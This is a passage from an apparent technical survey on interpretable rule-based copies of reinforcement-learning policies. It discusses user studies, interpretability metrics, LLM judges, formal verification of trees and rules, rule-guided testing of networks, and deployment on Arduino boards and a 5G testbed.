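Soft conditions, like those Silva and colleagues used for training, remove jumps by blending neighbouring formulas, but make the rules harder to read. In the original U-trees, new leaves inherited their parent's coefficients, which tended to limit jumps by keeping neighbouring formulas similar. Green and Sheppard found that this made their trees perform very poorly, and started each new leaf from small random coefficients instead.

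The control output of MAGNets with continuous actions cannot jump, because their small ReLU networks are continuous and their equations are not divided into regions.

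## Whether people understand the rules

Researchers often call a rule list interpretable because it is short, without checking whether anyone understands it. To check, they first have to decide what a person who understands the rules should be able to do.

### What understanding could mean

With the three-rule list for Mountain Car, a reader can look up the action for a car at −0.5 that is rolling left: push left. She may also be able to sum up the whole policy in a sentence. Now consider another list:

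1. If $v > 0$, push left.
2. Otherwise, push right.

This list is even easier to follow, and anyone could predict its actions perfectly. But it always pushes against the car's motion, so a car that starts on the valley floor never gets out. A reader has to know something about the task as well as the rules to spot the error.

Knowing when to distrust a list is even harder. The lane-keeping list discussed earlier steers straight when the car is 30 centimetres from the centre, because the data contained no such states. Readers cannot detect this gap from the rules alone and have to know where the data came from.

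*Simulatability* is how easily a person can work out a model's output by hand. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues follow Zachary Lipton in dividing it into how hard it is to compute the action for one state and how hard it is to read the entire policy. A balanced tree with 128 leaves needs only seven comparisons per action, but a reader has to study 127 conditions to know the whole policy.

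The reverse can also happen. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for Mountain Car that consists of three formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
y_{\text{none}} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The controller takes the action with the highest result. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.03, the results are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. The policy has only nine numbers, but every decision takes six multiplications. The three-rule list needs one comparison in the same state.

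Simulatability covers predicting actions and reading the whole policy. It does not cover spotting errors or knowing when to distrust the rules.

### An early test with 15 people

Silva and colleagues, who trained soft rules with PPO and then hardened them, ran an early user study of rule policies. Fifteen people filled in an online questionnaire about three cart-pole policies: a hardened decision tree, a hardened rule list and a simplified neural network. For each policy, participants worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also recorded how long the five answers took.

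Participants rated both the tree and the rule list well above the network. The reported statistics imply gaps of about 2.2 standard deviations for the tree and 1.5 for the list, based on the variation that remains after removing each participant's and each policy's average. Participants also used both faster than the network. The statistic for differences in time was 26, and its maximum of 30 would mean that the order of the three policies from fastest to slowest was the same for all 15 people.

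The paper does not compare the tree with the list, but one can calculate it. Each test statistic below is a difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is the same for every pair of policies, so subtracting one statistic from the other gives the statistic in the third row.

| Comparison | Ratings ($t$) | Time ($z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree minus network | 6.02 | −4.07 |
| Rule list minus network | 4.24 | −5.23 |
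| Tree minus rule list (calculated) | 1.78 | 1.16 |

People rated the tree somewhat higher and used the rule list somewhat faster. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, since test statistics up to about 2 are common when there is no real difference. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The network was also unusual. It had no activation functions, which made it equivalent to one linear formula per action, and Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights to spare participants tedious arithmetic. When participants saw the original weights afterwards, they said they would have given up. The study therefore compares rules with linear formulas and provides little evidence about deep networks, which nobody would try to compute by hand. It is relevant to methods such as ORCAID, whose rules contain linear formulas.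 If people find formulas slow and unpleasant to use, a list with two formulas may be harder for them than its length suggests.

A paper exercise like this can show that people are able to look up actions in a small policy and that they prefer one format to another. But the study does not report how many answers were correct, and a quick answer may be wrong. Participants always had the policy in front of them, and nobody had to find a fault in it or decide whether to switch off the controller.

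The policies may have been very small, too. According to the appendix, the best cart-pole models had two leaves or two rules, although the tree printed for that task has two redundant nodes, so it must be larger. One of the lunar-lander lists from the same experiments would have been a harder test. It has many rules that can never apply, and asking participants to find them would test whether they can follow the whole list.

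### Fifty people and a Ms. Pac-Man tree

*ReShap* tested 50 people on one policy, a decision tree copied from a PPO network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four questions, participants had to infer the tree's action from some feature values. *ReShap* recorded their answers and response times. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5.

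The paper presents the answers, times and ratings as charts, and its text gives no overall accuracy, average time or average rating. Since participants used only one model, even excellent results could not show that the tree is easier to understand than another model. The conclusion that ReShap preserves "human comprehensibility and trust" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The description of the method mentions pairs of gameplay clips from the original and copied policies, which would have allowed a comparison, but participants in the experiment rated only the tree.

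The questions also do not seem to fit the tree. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but every question gives values for features 2, 4 and 12 and omits feature 13. The values are also on a different scale. In the first question they are about 6,910, 2,008 and 15,112, while the feature values in the paper's worked examples for this game are all below 13. Participants may have been meant to treat missing features as zero, or the questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree. Until this is resolved, the answers, right or wrong, are weak evidence about comprehension.

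Another problem is that the questions are based on the printed tree, which the researchers pruned to three levels for legibility. The fidelity and return in the paper come from the full tree, so a participant who trusts the small tree has not seen the model that produced those results.

### When performance and opinion differ

People's ratings of an explanation can differ from how well it helps them answer questions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks, using either a new kind of policy summary or a baseline that shows the agents' policy graphs side by side. The new summary improved their answers, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it, even though they learned their scores before rating. The researchers suggest that people were used to the baseline's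 flowchart-like layout.

These summaries were not rule lists, but the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on people's opinions. People may rate a decision tree highly because it also looks like a flowchart.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a study with a more informative design. Participants observe two agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and read a text explanation of their behaviour. They judge whether the explanation is reasonable and whether it is helpful, and say what the agent will do next according to the explanation. The researchers can then check whether the explanations people find helpful also lead them to correct predictions. Participants read text rather than rules, although the method distils the policies into decision trees.

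### Counting rules and parameters

Studies with people are expensive, so most researchers use a stand-in, usually the number of rules, nodes or parameters. Two rules from the trees in *ReShap* show what such a count leaves out:

- If feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7.
- If the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02 and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1, fire the main engine.

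Each rule has three conditions and three thresholds, so the rules get the same score. People would probably also do equally well with each rule when tested on looking up actions, because anyone can compare numbers with thresholds.

But an engineer can see that the lunar-lander rule slows a lander that is falling fast. She can also ask why the rule does not mention the lander's angle, since the main engine would push a tilted lander sideways. (The full tree may check the angle further down.) She cannot evaluate the Ms. Pac-Man rule this way, because its features come from a neural network that compresses the screen into 16 numbers. According to the paper, these numbers have no explicit meaning.

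A language model's explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man rule does not help because it only repeats the rule. According to the explanation, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

Counts also depend on notation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues calculate a size of 16 for their two-rule Mountain Car example: 5 coefficients in the conditions, 5 numbers in the formulas, and 6 uses of conditions to describe the two regions. Writing the same policy as a decision list would reduce the size to 13, because the second rule would need only the word "otherwise".

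Counts are still useful for comparing models of the same type with the same variables. A tree with 1,000 leaves is harder to read than its pruned version with ten.

### Measuring time and memory

Kohler and colleagues argue that the number of nodes in a tree cannot by itself measure how well people understand its decisions, because a person working out one action reads only one path. They propose using the time a computer needs to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

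Policies can be compared fairly only if they are all in the same form. Otherwise, a neural network might seem simple only because a software library performs its calculations efficiently. The researchers therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that performs one operation after another, with every number written out. The three formulas for Mountain Car above come from such a program.

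Researchers copied neural networks into about 40,000 linear policies, trees, oblique trees and small networks. To validate their interpretability measures, they compared the scores of the policies for simple control tasks with earlier findings about people. Before unfolding, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of size, whereas people find that a model's size affects how interpretable it is. After unfolding, the scores varied with size.

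Trees scored as easier to understand than networks when measured by computing time, which agrees with several user studies. When measured by program size, a network could score as easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree. Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with the time a program needs to prove properties of a network, but that too measures a computer's effort.

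The validation had no participants of its own, and it reproduces broad findings. A simple parameter count would also rank large trees below small ones. The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite in favor of trees concern classification, where a person makes one decision at a time. A controller makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and the researchers suggest that an operator might need to consult the policy repeatedly during an episode.

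Computing time is also likely to understate how much harder people find a formula than a threshold. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.03 about as quickly as it checks whether 0.03 is positive, but most people find the multiplication much harder.

Another weakness is that the two three-condition rules should take almost the same time to compute, because the program makes the same kind of comparison in both. The less meaningful version can even score better on size in bytes. In an unfolded program, the lander's vertical velocity would appear as `s[3]`. Replacing this with `vertical_velocity` would make the program easier to read but add 13 characters each time the variable appears.

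### Ratings by language models

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models as judges of ORCAID's rules. Each judge scored models from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. Seven questions came from a published checklist for explanations of reinforcement learning, and the researchers wrote the other eight for rules and trees that control systems. A final question asked for an overall verdict. The judges did not see how well the policies performed.

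In seven of the nine tasks, every judge preferred ORCAID to a CART tree, and in eight they all preferred it to Cubist, which also gives each rule a linear formula. The table shows average scores for one of the simplest tasks and the two exceptions.

| Task | ORCAID and tree | ORCAID and Cubist |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 4.3 and 2.1 | 4.4 and 2.5 |
| Hopper | 2.6 and 2.8 | 3.0 and 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.6 and 3.0 | 3.5 and 2.7 |

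ORCAID's HalfCheetah model scored 2.6 when compared with the tree and 3.5 when compared with Cubist. If the judges saw the same model both times, which seems likely, the score depends heavily on the model it was compared with. A score of 3.5 therefore does not mean that a model with about 3,000 numbers is fairly easy to understand.

It is unknown whether people would agree with the judges, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave that question and a human survey to future work. In the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite, people found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique trees and other models with equations, but the judges preferred ORCAID, which has both oblique conditions and equations. These findings do not strictly conflict, because the ORCAID model for Mountain Car has two rules and the tree has roughly 27 leaves, so people might also prefer the rules. But a language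 model can work through a weighted sum with little trouble, so it may underestimate how much the equations would bother a human reader.

Unlike a program that counts parameters, language models can read variable names, so they could in principle favour the lunar-lander rule over the Ms. Pac-Man rule. The ORCAID ratings don't show whether they would, because both models in each comparison used the same state variables. A researcher could test the judges by showing them the same list with named and with numbered variables, or by giving them the Mountain Car list that always brakes. A judge would be correct to rate that list as clear, but if it also called the list a sensible policy, it would not have understood it.

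### Trust in a misleading copy

Even people who understand a surrogate perfectly may draw the wrong conclusions about the network. Suppose a robot's network stops in 990 of 1,000 recorded states with a person ahead and drives on in the other ten. The best single rule for these states is "if a person is ahead, stop", which agrees with the network in 99% of them. An engineer looking for such faults may read this simple, sensible rule and approve the network, because the rule leaves out the ten states in which the robot drives on. A readable rule could be more dangerous here than an unreadable network, which would not give her false confidence.

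People's errors in reading a list also combine with the list's errors in copying the network. Suppose people work out the list's action correctly in 95% of states, and the list matches the network in 90%. With two actions and unrelated errors, they predict the network correctly in $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86\%$ of states. *ReShap* counts an answer as correct if it matches the tree, so the study could not detect the tree's copying errors.

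A copy can also perform better than the network it imitates, so people who judge the network by its copy can overrate it. In one lunar-lander experiment in the same paper, a set of linear formulas matched a DQN's action in 73% of states and earned almost twice its return.

People's trust in the rules should depend on whether the rules are right about the network, so a high trust rating is not in itself a success. Researchers can't tell from a single overall rating whether trust varies in this way. They would have to include states where the rules and the network disagree and see whether people become more cautious.

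Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that rule models could replace the network as the controller and improve further through training in the environment. Because the rules would then choose the actions, they could no longer misrepresent the controller.

Using the rules as the controller works only if they control well enough in the form that people read. Two rules may be enough for Mountain Car, but ORCAID's HalfCheetah model performed worse than the network and was too large to check by hand. In Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network would still have to compute the tree's 16 features, so a large part of the controller would remain unreadable. The Mountain Car list that always brakes shows that people can also overlook a mistake in rules that are in control.

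Even if the rule list replaces the network, an engineer who has to explain what the network did last week still needs to know where the two differ. Each rule could be printed with how often the network's actions match it and an example of a mismatch. McCarthy and colleagues gave such figures for their gridworld rules, and one low figure pointed to a real fault in the agents. For the robot, a single recorded state in which the network drove towards a person would probably correct an engineer's trust better than the 99% figure.

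## Verification, testing and running on small devices

A readable policy can still act unsafely in a state that no reader thought to check, whereas a proof covers every state. Engineers often want to prove properties of the form "whenever the state satisfies $P$, the output must satisfy $Q$". For example, whenever a car is rolling left in a certain part of the valley, the force must be at most −0.5.

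### Proving a property region by region

For a rule policy, a program can check such a property one rule at a time:

1. Find the part of the rule's region where $P$ holds. In a decision list, leave out the states that earlier rules catch.
2. Compute the lowest and highest output in that part.
3. Check that the whole range satisfies $Q$. If it doesn't, the state with the worst output is a counterexample.

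If the output is constant, the second step is trivial. If it is a linear formula $b + \sum_j w_j s_j$ and each variable $s_j$ runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the highest output is

$$b + \sum_j \max(w_j l_j,\; w_j u_j),$$

and the lowest has min in place of max. Regions with slanted borders require a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The second rule of ORCAID's policy for continuous Mountain Car outputs a force of $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is the scaled position and $v$ the scaled velocity. For positions from −0.66 to −0.30 and velocities from −0.042 to −0.014, $x$ runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and $v$ from 0.2 to 0.4. If this rule applies throughout that region, the highest force is $0.3 - 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.7$ and the lowest is $0.18 - 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.92$, so the force is at most −0.5 everywhere in the region.

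Proving what the car will do next also requires the equations of motion. In each step, the simulator adds 0.0015 times the force to the velocity and subtracts $0.0025\cos(3 \times \text{position})$. Over these positions, the slope changes the velocity by between −0.00155 and 0.00099. The next velocity is at most $-0.014 - 0.00105 + 0.00099 \approx -0.0141$ and at least −0.0449, so the car is still rolling left.

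The second step repeats the calculation from the new box, which may extend into another rule's region. The calculation combines the worst force with the worst slope even if no single state has both, so the boxes tend to grow faster than the set of states the car can reach. After many steps, the proof may fail even if the policy is safe.

### Proofs about copied trees

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees small enough for such proofs. In one task, a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they wanted to prove that the ball never gets past the paddle. Because a game can last forever, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again from the new position.

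The ball's movement and the tree's decisions are both piecewise linear, so the claim that the tree never loses can be written as a formula of linear inequalities. The Z3 solver searched for a state that violates it. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in simulation, but Z3 found a losing state. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding a node with a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took under five seconds.

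The proof for cart-pole is much weaker. It uses a linear approximation of the physics and shows that a tree with one condition keeps the pole close to upright for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove *stability*, meaning that the system returns to its target state after a small disturbance. Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both achieved the maximum return, because a pole that sways forever without falling loses no reward. They therefore fitted a new tree to a classical controller that plans with a model of the physics.

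For this tree, a program found a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. The proof covers every state with all four variables within 0.03 of the target, and it again uses approximate physics. The tree is a copy of a classical controller rather than a neural network.

For Atari Pong, they had no equations of motion, so they measured *robustness* instead, which is how far the state can change before the action does. In a tree with single-variable thresholds, this is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. Computing it for the 769-node tree took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It analysed a different network from the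 one the tree copied, so the times show only that trees are much easier to analyse. Robustness is also not the same as safety, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust.

### Checking Mountain Car in 252 cells

The equations in MAGNets do not divide the state space into regions, so Dey and colleagues split it into a grid. For Mountain Car, steps of 0.1 in position and 0.01 in velocity gave $18 \times 14 = 252$ cells. In each cell, they used a tool called Sherlock to compute the range of each small network's output, then calculated the range of each action's logit from these. If one action's lowest logit is above the highest logits of the others, that action is certain throughout the cell. A few cells had more than one possible action.

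In some cells the policy does switch between actions, but in others the calculation may include actions that the policy never takes there. Suppose $M_5$ runs from 1.5 to 3 in a cell and the other small networks output zero. The logit for no push then runs from 0.48 to 0.91 and the logit for right from 0.73 to 2.12. These ranges overlap, so both actions seem possible. Computing the range of the difference instead shows that the car always pushes right, because right minus no push equals $0.64M_5 - 0.714$, which is at least 0.246 throughout the cell.

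Dey and colleagues suggest splitting uncertain cells until each has a single action. This helps when the calculation is too conservative, but a slanted or curved boundary between two actions always passes through some cells, however small. With more state variables, even a coarse grid takes a lot of computation, since dividing each of eight variables into 14 intervals gives about 1.5 billion cells.

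The result is a map of the policy's actions. Proving that the policy is safe would also require specifying which actions are unsafe in which cells.

### From the rules to the network

Proving a property of the rules does not prove it for the network they copy. In simplified Pong, Z3 found a fault in the tree that the network did not have, but Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the network had other faults.

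Carrying a proof over to the network requires a number $\delta$ such that the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$ in every state of the region. If the rules' output lies between $l$ and $u$, the network's output lies between $l - \delta$ and $u + \delta$. In the Mountain Car box, the rules' force is at most −0.7. If $\delta = 0.15$, the network's force is at most −0.55 and the property still holds, but if $\delta = 0.3$, the force could be as high as −0.4 and the proof fails. For discrete actions, the rules' best logit must lead the others by more than $2\delta$.

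To get $\delta$ from fidelity at sampled states, one also needs a limit on how quickly the outputs can change, because the error may be larger between samples. Suppose an engineer compares the network and the rule at 441 points in the box, spaced 0.01 apart in the scaled variables, and the largest error is 0.05. Every state in the box is within 0.005 of one of these points in both variables. In the max norm, the rule's formula has a slope of 1.1. If the network's slope is at most 10, the error can grow by at most $11.1 \times 0.005 \approx 0.056$ between points, so $\delta = 0.106$.

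For deep networks, the provable slope limits are often far above the actual slopes, so the engineer needs far more points, especially with many state variables. A verification tool could instead compute the largest difference $\delta$ between the network and the rules. But this is usually about as hard as checking the safety property on the network itself, so using the rules saves work only if the engineer can use the same $\delta$ for many properties.

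If the rules replace the network as the controller, the proof does not need $\delta$, but it still depends on the equations of motion being accurate enough.

### Using rules to test the network

Rules can help to find faults in a network even if they copy it imperfectly. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* introduces a method for this called LEGIBLE:

1. Learn rules for when a DQN takes each action and when it avoids it, and keep those that are at least 90% accurate and cover at least 1% of states.
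2. Extend each rule to similar situations with a known symmetry. In Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also gives rules for east, south and west.
3. Let the network play while enforcing these rules. If the rules that apply prescribe exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value among those the rules do not forbid.
4. Compare the return with the network's return without the rules.

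If the agent earns a significantly higher return when rules restrict its actions, that is evidence of a weakness in the network. In two Pac-Man levels, for example, the agent did better when rules stopped it from walking into walls where there was no food. The networks had learned to avoid such moves in one direction, but in others only under additional conditions.

The researchers trained five networks for each of six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving tasks. They tested about 20 to 120 sets of related rules per network. For comparison, they tried random rules and random interventions, which forced or blocked actions in about 3% of states. The table shows the percentage of tests that found a weakness.

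| Task | LEGIBLE | Random rules | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (range over six levels) | 8–16 | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| Highway | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Highway, fast version | 12 | 20 | 7 |
| Merging | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| Intersection | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Roundabout | 11 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper's text gives LEGIBLE's range as 5% to 24%, but the 24% belongs to the random rules.)

Symmetry clearly helped in Pac-Man, but random rules found more weaknesses in three of the driving tasks. The left and right lanes may not be symmetric, for instance, if the exit is on one side. LEGIBLE's advantage in those tasks is that its rules explain a weakness by showing that the network acts sensibly in one situation but not in its mirror image.

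With a significance threshold of 0.05, a few per cent of useless rule sets can pass by chance, so the 5% for the highway task is weak evidence by itself. In the next, more convincing experiment, the researchers combined rule sets that had found weaknesses, as long as each addition increased the return, and compared the result with networks trained for twice as long.

| Task | Network | Twice the training | Network with rules |
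|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, original level without capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 |
| Highway | 42 | 69 | 110 |
| Highway, fast version | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 |

Selecting rules by measured return favours lucky combinations, but most of these gains are many times the standard error.

This test runs the network itself, unlike a proof about a surrogate, so a higher return is direct evidence about the network. If no rule set raises the return, the network may still have faults that these rules don't address. The test can also miss the faults that matter most for safety, because a rare crash may hardly affect the average return.

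### Mirrored rules for continuous actions

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapted LEGIBLE to ORCAID's rules. They choose a rule and mirror its region by reversing the sign of one or more variables in its conditions. When the system enters the mirrored region, the rule's formula sets the control output; elsewhere, the network does. Their significance test accounts for the number of mirrored rules they try.

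At a fixed model size, mirrored ORCAID rules improved the network in 38% of tests on the inverted double pendulum, while rules from CART, Cubist and RuleFit never did. On HalfCheetah, CART rules improved it in 19% of tests and ORCAID rules in 14%. In a further experiment, the researchers started with the smallest model and moved to a larger one whenever they found no improvement. On the lunar lander, this procedure found an improvement with ORCAID rules in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on how many regions and variables the researchers mirrored. The largest gain was 8.2%. CART trees led to an improvement in every run, but they had up to ten model sizes to try instead of five, and their largest gain was 4.9%.

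The mirrored rules are often not true mirror images. Suppose a controller applies a force of $2\theta + 0.3$ to a pole at angle $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$ the force is 0.5, so by symmetry it should be −0.5 at $\theta = -0.1$. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues keep the formula unchanged, which gives 0.1. The unchanged formula is correct only if it has no constant term and the mirroring reverses every variable that changes sign in the real mirror image. In their Swimmer example, they reverse the angle of only one joint.

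These rules are therefore better seen as informed guesses than as known symmetries. A significantly higher return is still evidence that the network could do better, but it doesn't show that it failed to learn a symmetry.

### Running on an Arduino

The proofs and tests above all use simulated systems or mathematical models. Dey and colleagues also simulated the lander and the car, but they ran their copies on small devices, including the Arduino Uno and the Jetson Nano. The Arduino Uno is a cheap circuit board with 2 kilobytes of working memory and 32 kilobytes for the program. The Jetson Nano is a much more powerful board with a graphics processor.

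| Task and controller | Time on Arduino Uno | Memory on Arduino Uno | Time on Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous lunar lander, original network | did not fit | did not fit | 335–351 ms |
| Continuous lunar lander, MAGNets | 3.1 ms | 751 bytes | 4–5 ms |
| Continuous Mountain Car, original network | did not fit | did not fit | 330–333 ms |
| Continuous Mountain Car, MAGNets | 0.95 ms | 1,327 bytes | 2 ms |

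The original networks were too large to fit. The lander's network has 17,922 parameters, which take up about 72 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each, while the copy has about 200 parameters.

The times on the Jetson Nano are less informative. A network with 18,000 parameters needs about that many multiplications per decision, which should take far less than a millisecond on this board. Most of the 335 milliseconds is therefore probably software overhead, and a more efficient program might remove much of the difference.

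The experiment shows that a compact copy can run on very cheap hardware. The copy that ran on the Arduino was a group of small neural networks and a few linear equations, so the result does not establish that rules are necessary.

### Rules in a 5G network

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested rules on real equipment. Its method, DeRAN, copies neural networks that manage a mobile phone network. The researchers built an indoor 5G network with several cells, using commercial radio units and 14 smartphones. The setup was realistic, but a program generated the data traffic, and it was not an operator's network with customers. Each controller completed five runs of about 83 minutes, making 10,000 decisions per run, one every half second.

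One task was *handover*, deciding when a phone should switch from its current cell to a neighbouring one. The original controller was a type of DQN. DeRAN first uses small neural networks to summarise the measurements as five numbers between 0 and 1, such as current signal quality and the load on the new cell, and the rules use only these numbers.

During training, the conditions are soft, so each has a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is 0.9 that the new signal is strong and 0.2 that the new cell has a low load, a rule for switching that requires both has a strength of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. An action's logit is a weighted average of the strengths of the rules for that action. If a second rule for switching has a strength of 0.6, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the logit for switching is $0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.306$.

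This design builds on NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues developed for games (*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, 2023). NUDGE uses a network to find promising rules but trains the rules' weights on reward, whereas DeRAN trains the weights to copy the network.

Because each logit is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, two logits can never differ by more than 1. The soft rules therefore cannot reproduce a strong preference of the original controller, although they can still rank the actions correctly. After training, DeRAN drops rules with low weights and turns the rest into an ordinary decision list:

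```
if new signal - present signal > 0.12 and new load < 0.47:            switch
else if present signal < 0.32 and new signal > 0.58:                  switch
else if poor service > 0.50 and new signal > 0.63 and new load < 0.42: switch
else:                                                                stay
```

The second rule applies only when the new signal is stronger by more than 0.26, so the first rule must have failed because the new cell's load was at least 0.47. The second rule therefore moves a phone with a weak signal to a busy cell.

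The list is short enough to verify by hand. An operator might want to know, for example, whether it ever switches a phone to a weaker signal. The first two rules never do, because both require the new signal to be stronger. The third rule does when, for instance, the present signal is 0.9, the new signal is 0.7, the new load is 0.3 and the poor-service score is 0.6. This may be sensible, since service is poor despite the strong signal. But the proof covers only the five summary numbers. A proof about actual radio signals would also have to cover the neural networks that compute those numbers.

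DeRAN also has a *shield*, in which another small neural network estimates the risk that the list's action will cause poor service. If the risk is too high, the shield replaces the action with one that worked in a similar situation. The table shows how much the shield contributes to handover. The last column is the delay that only 1% of decisions exceed.

| Controller | Reward relative to original | Delay |
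|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 172 ms |
| DeRAN | 87% | 135 ms |
| DeRAN without the shield | 81% | 265 ms |
| DeRAN with a neural network instead of rules | 87% | 148 ms |
| DeRAN with raw measurements instead of summaries | 54% | 388 ms |

The rules by themselves caused longer delays than the original network, and DeRAN did better only with the shield. The original network had no shield and might also have improved with one. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the reported rewards are positive even though the reward formula for handover consists only of penalties. The researchers must have rescaled the rewards, and the percentages depend on how they did it.

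In the second task, DeRAN divided radio capacity among three types of traffic, using one formula for each type instead of if-then rules. It earned 78% of the original network's reward. With the shield, users fell short of their target data rate in 3.6% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the original network and 17.6% for DeRAN without the shield.

A neural network that used the same summary numbers did better than the formulas, with 87% of the reward. In the handover task, it did no better than the rules, so the if-then form seems to have hardly reduced performance there. The gap to the original controller probably comes from reducing the measurements to five numbers.
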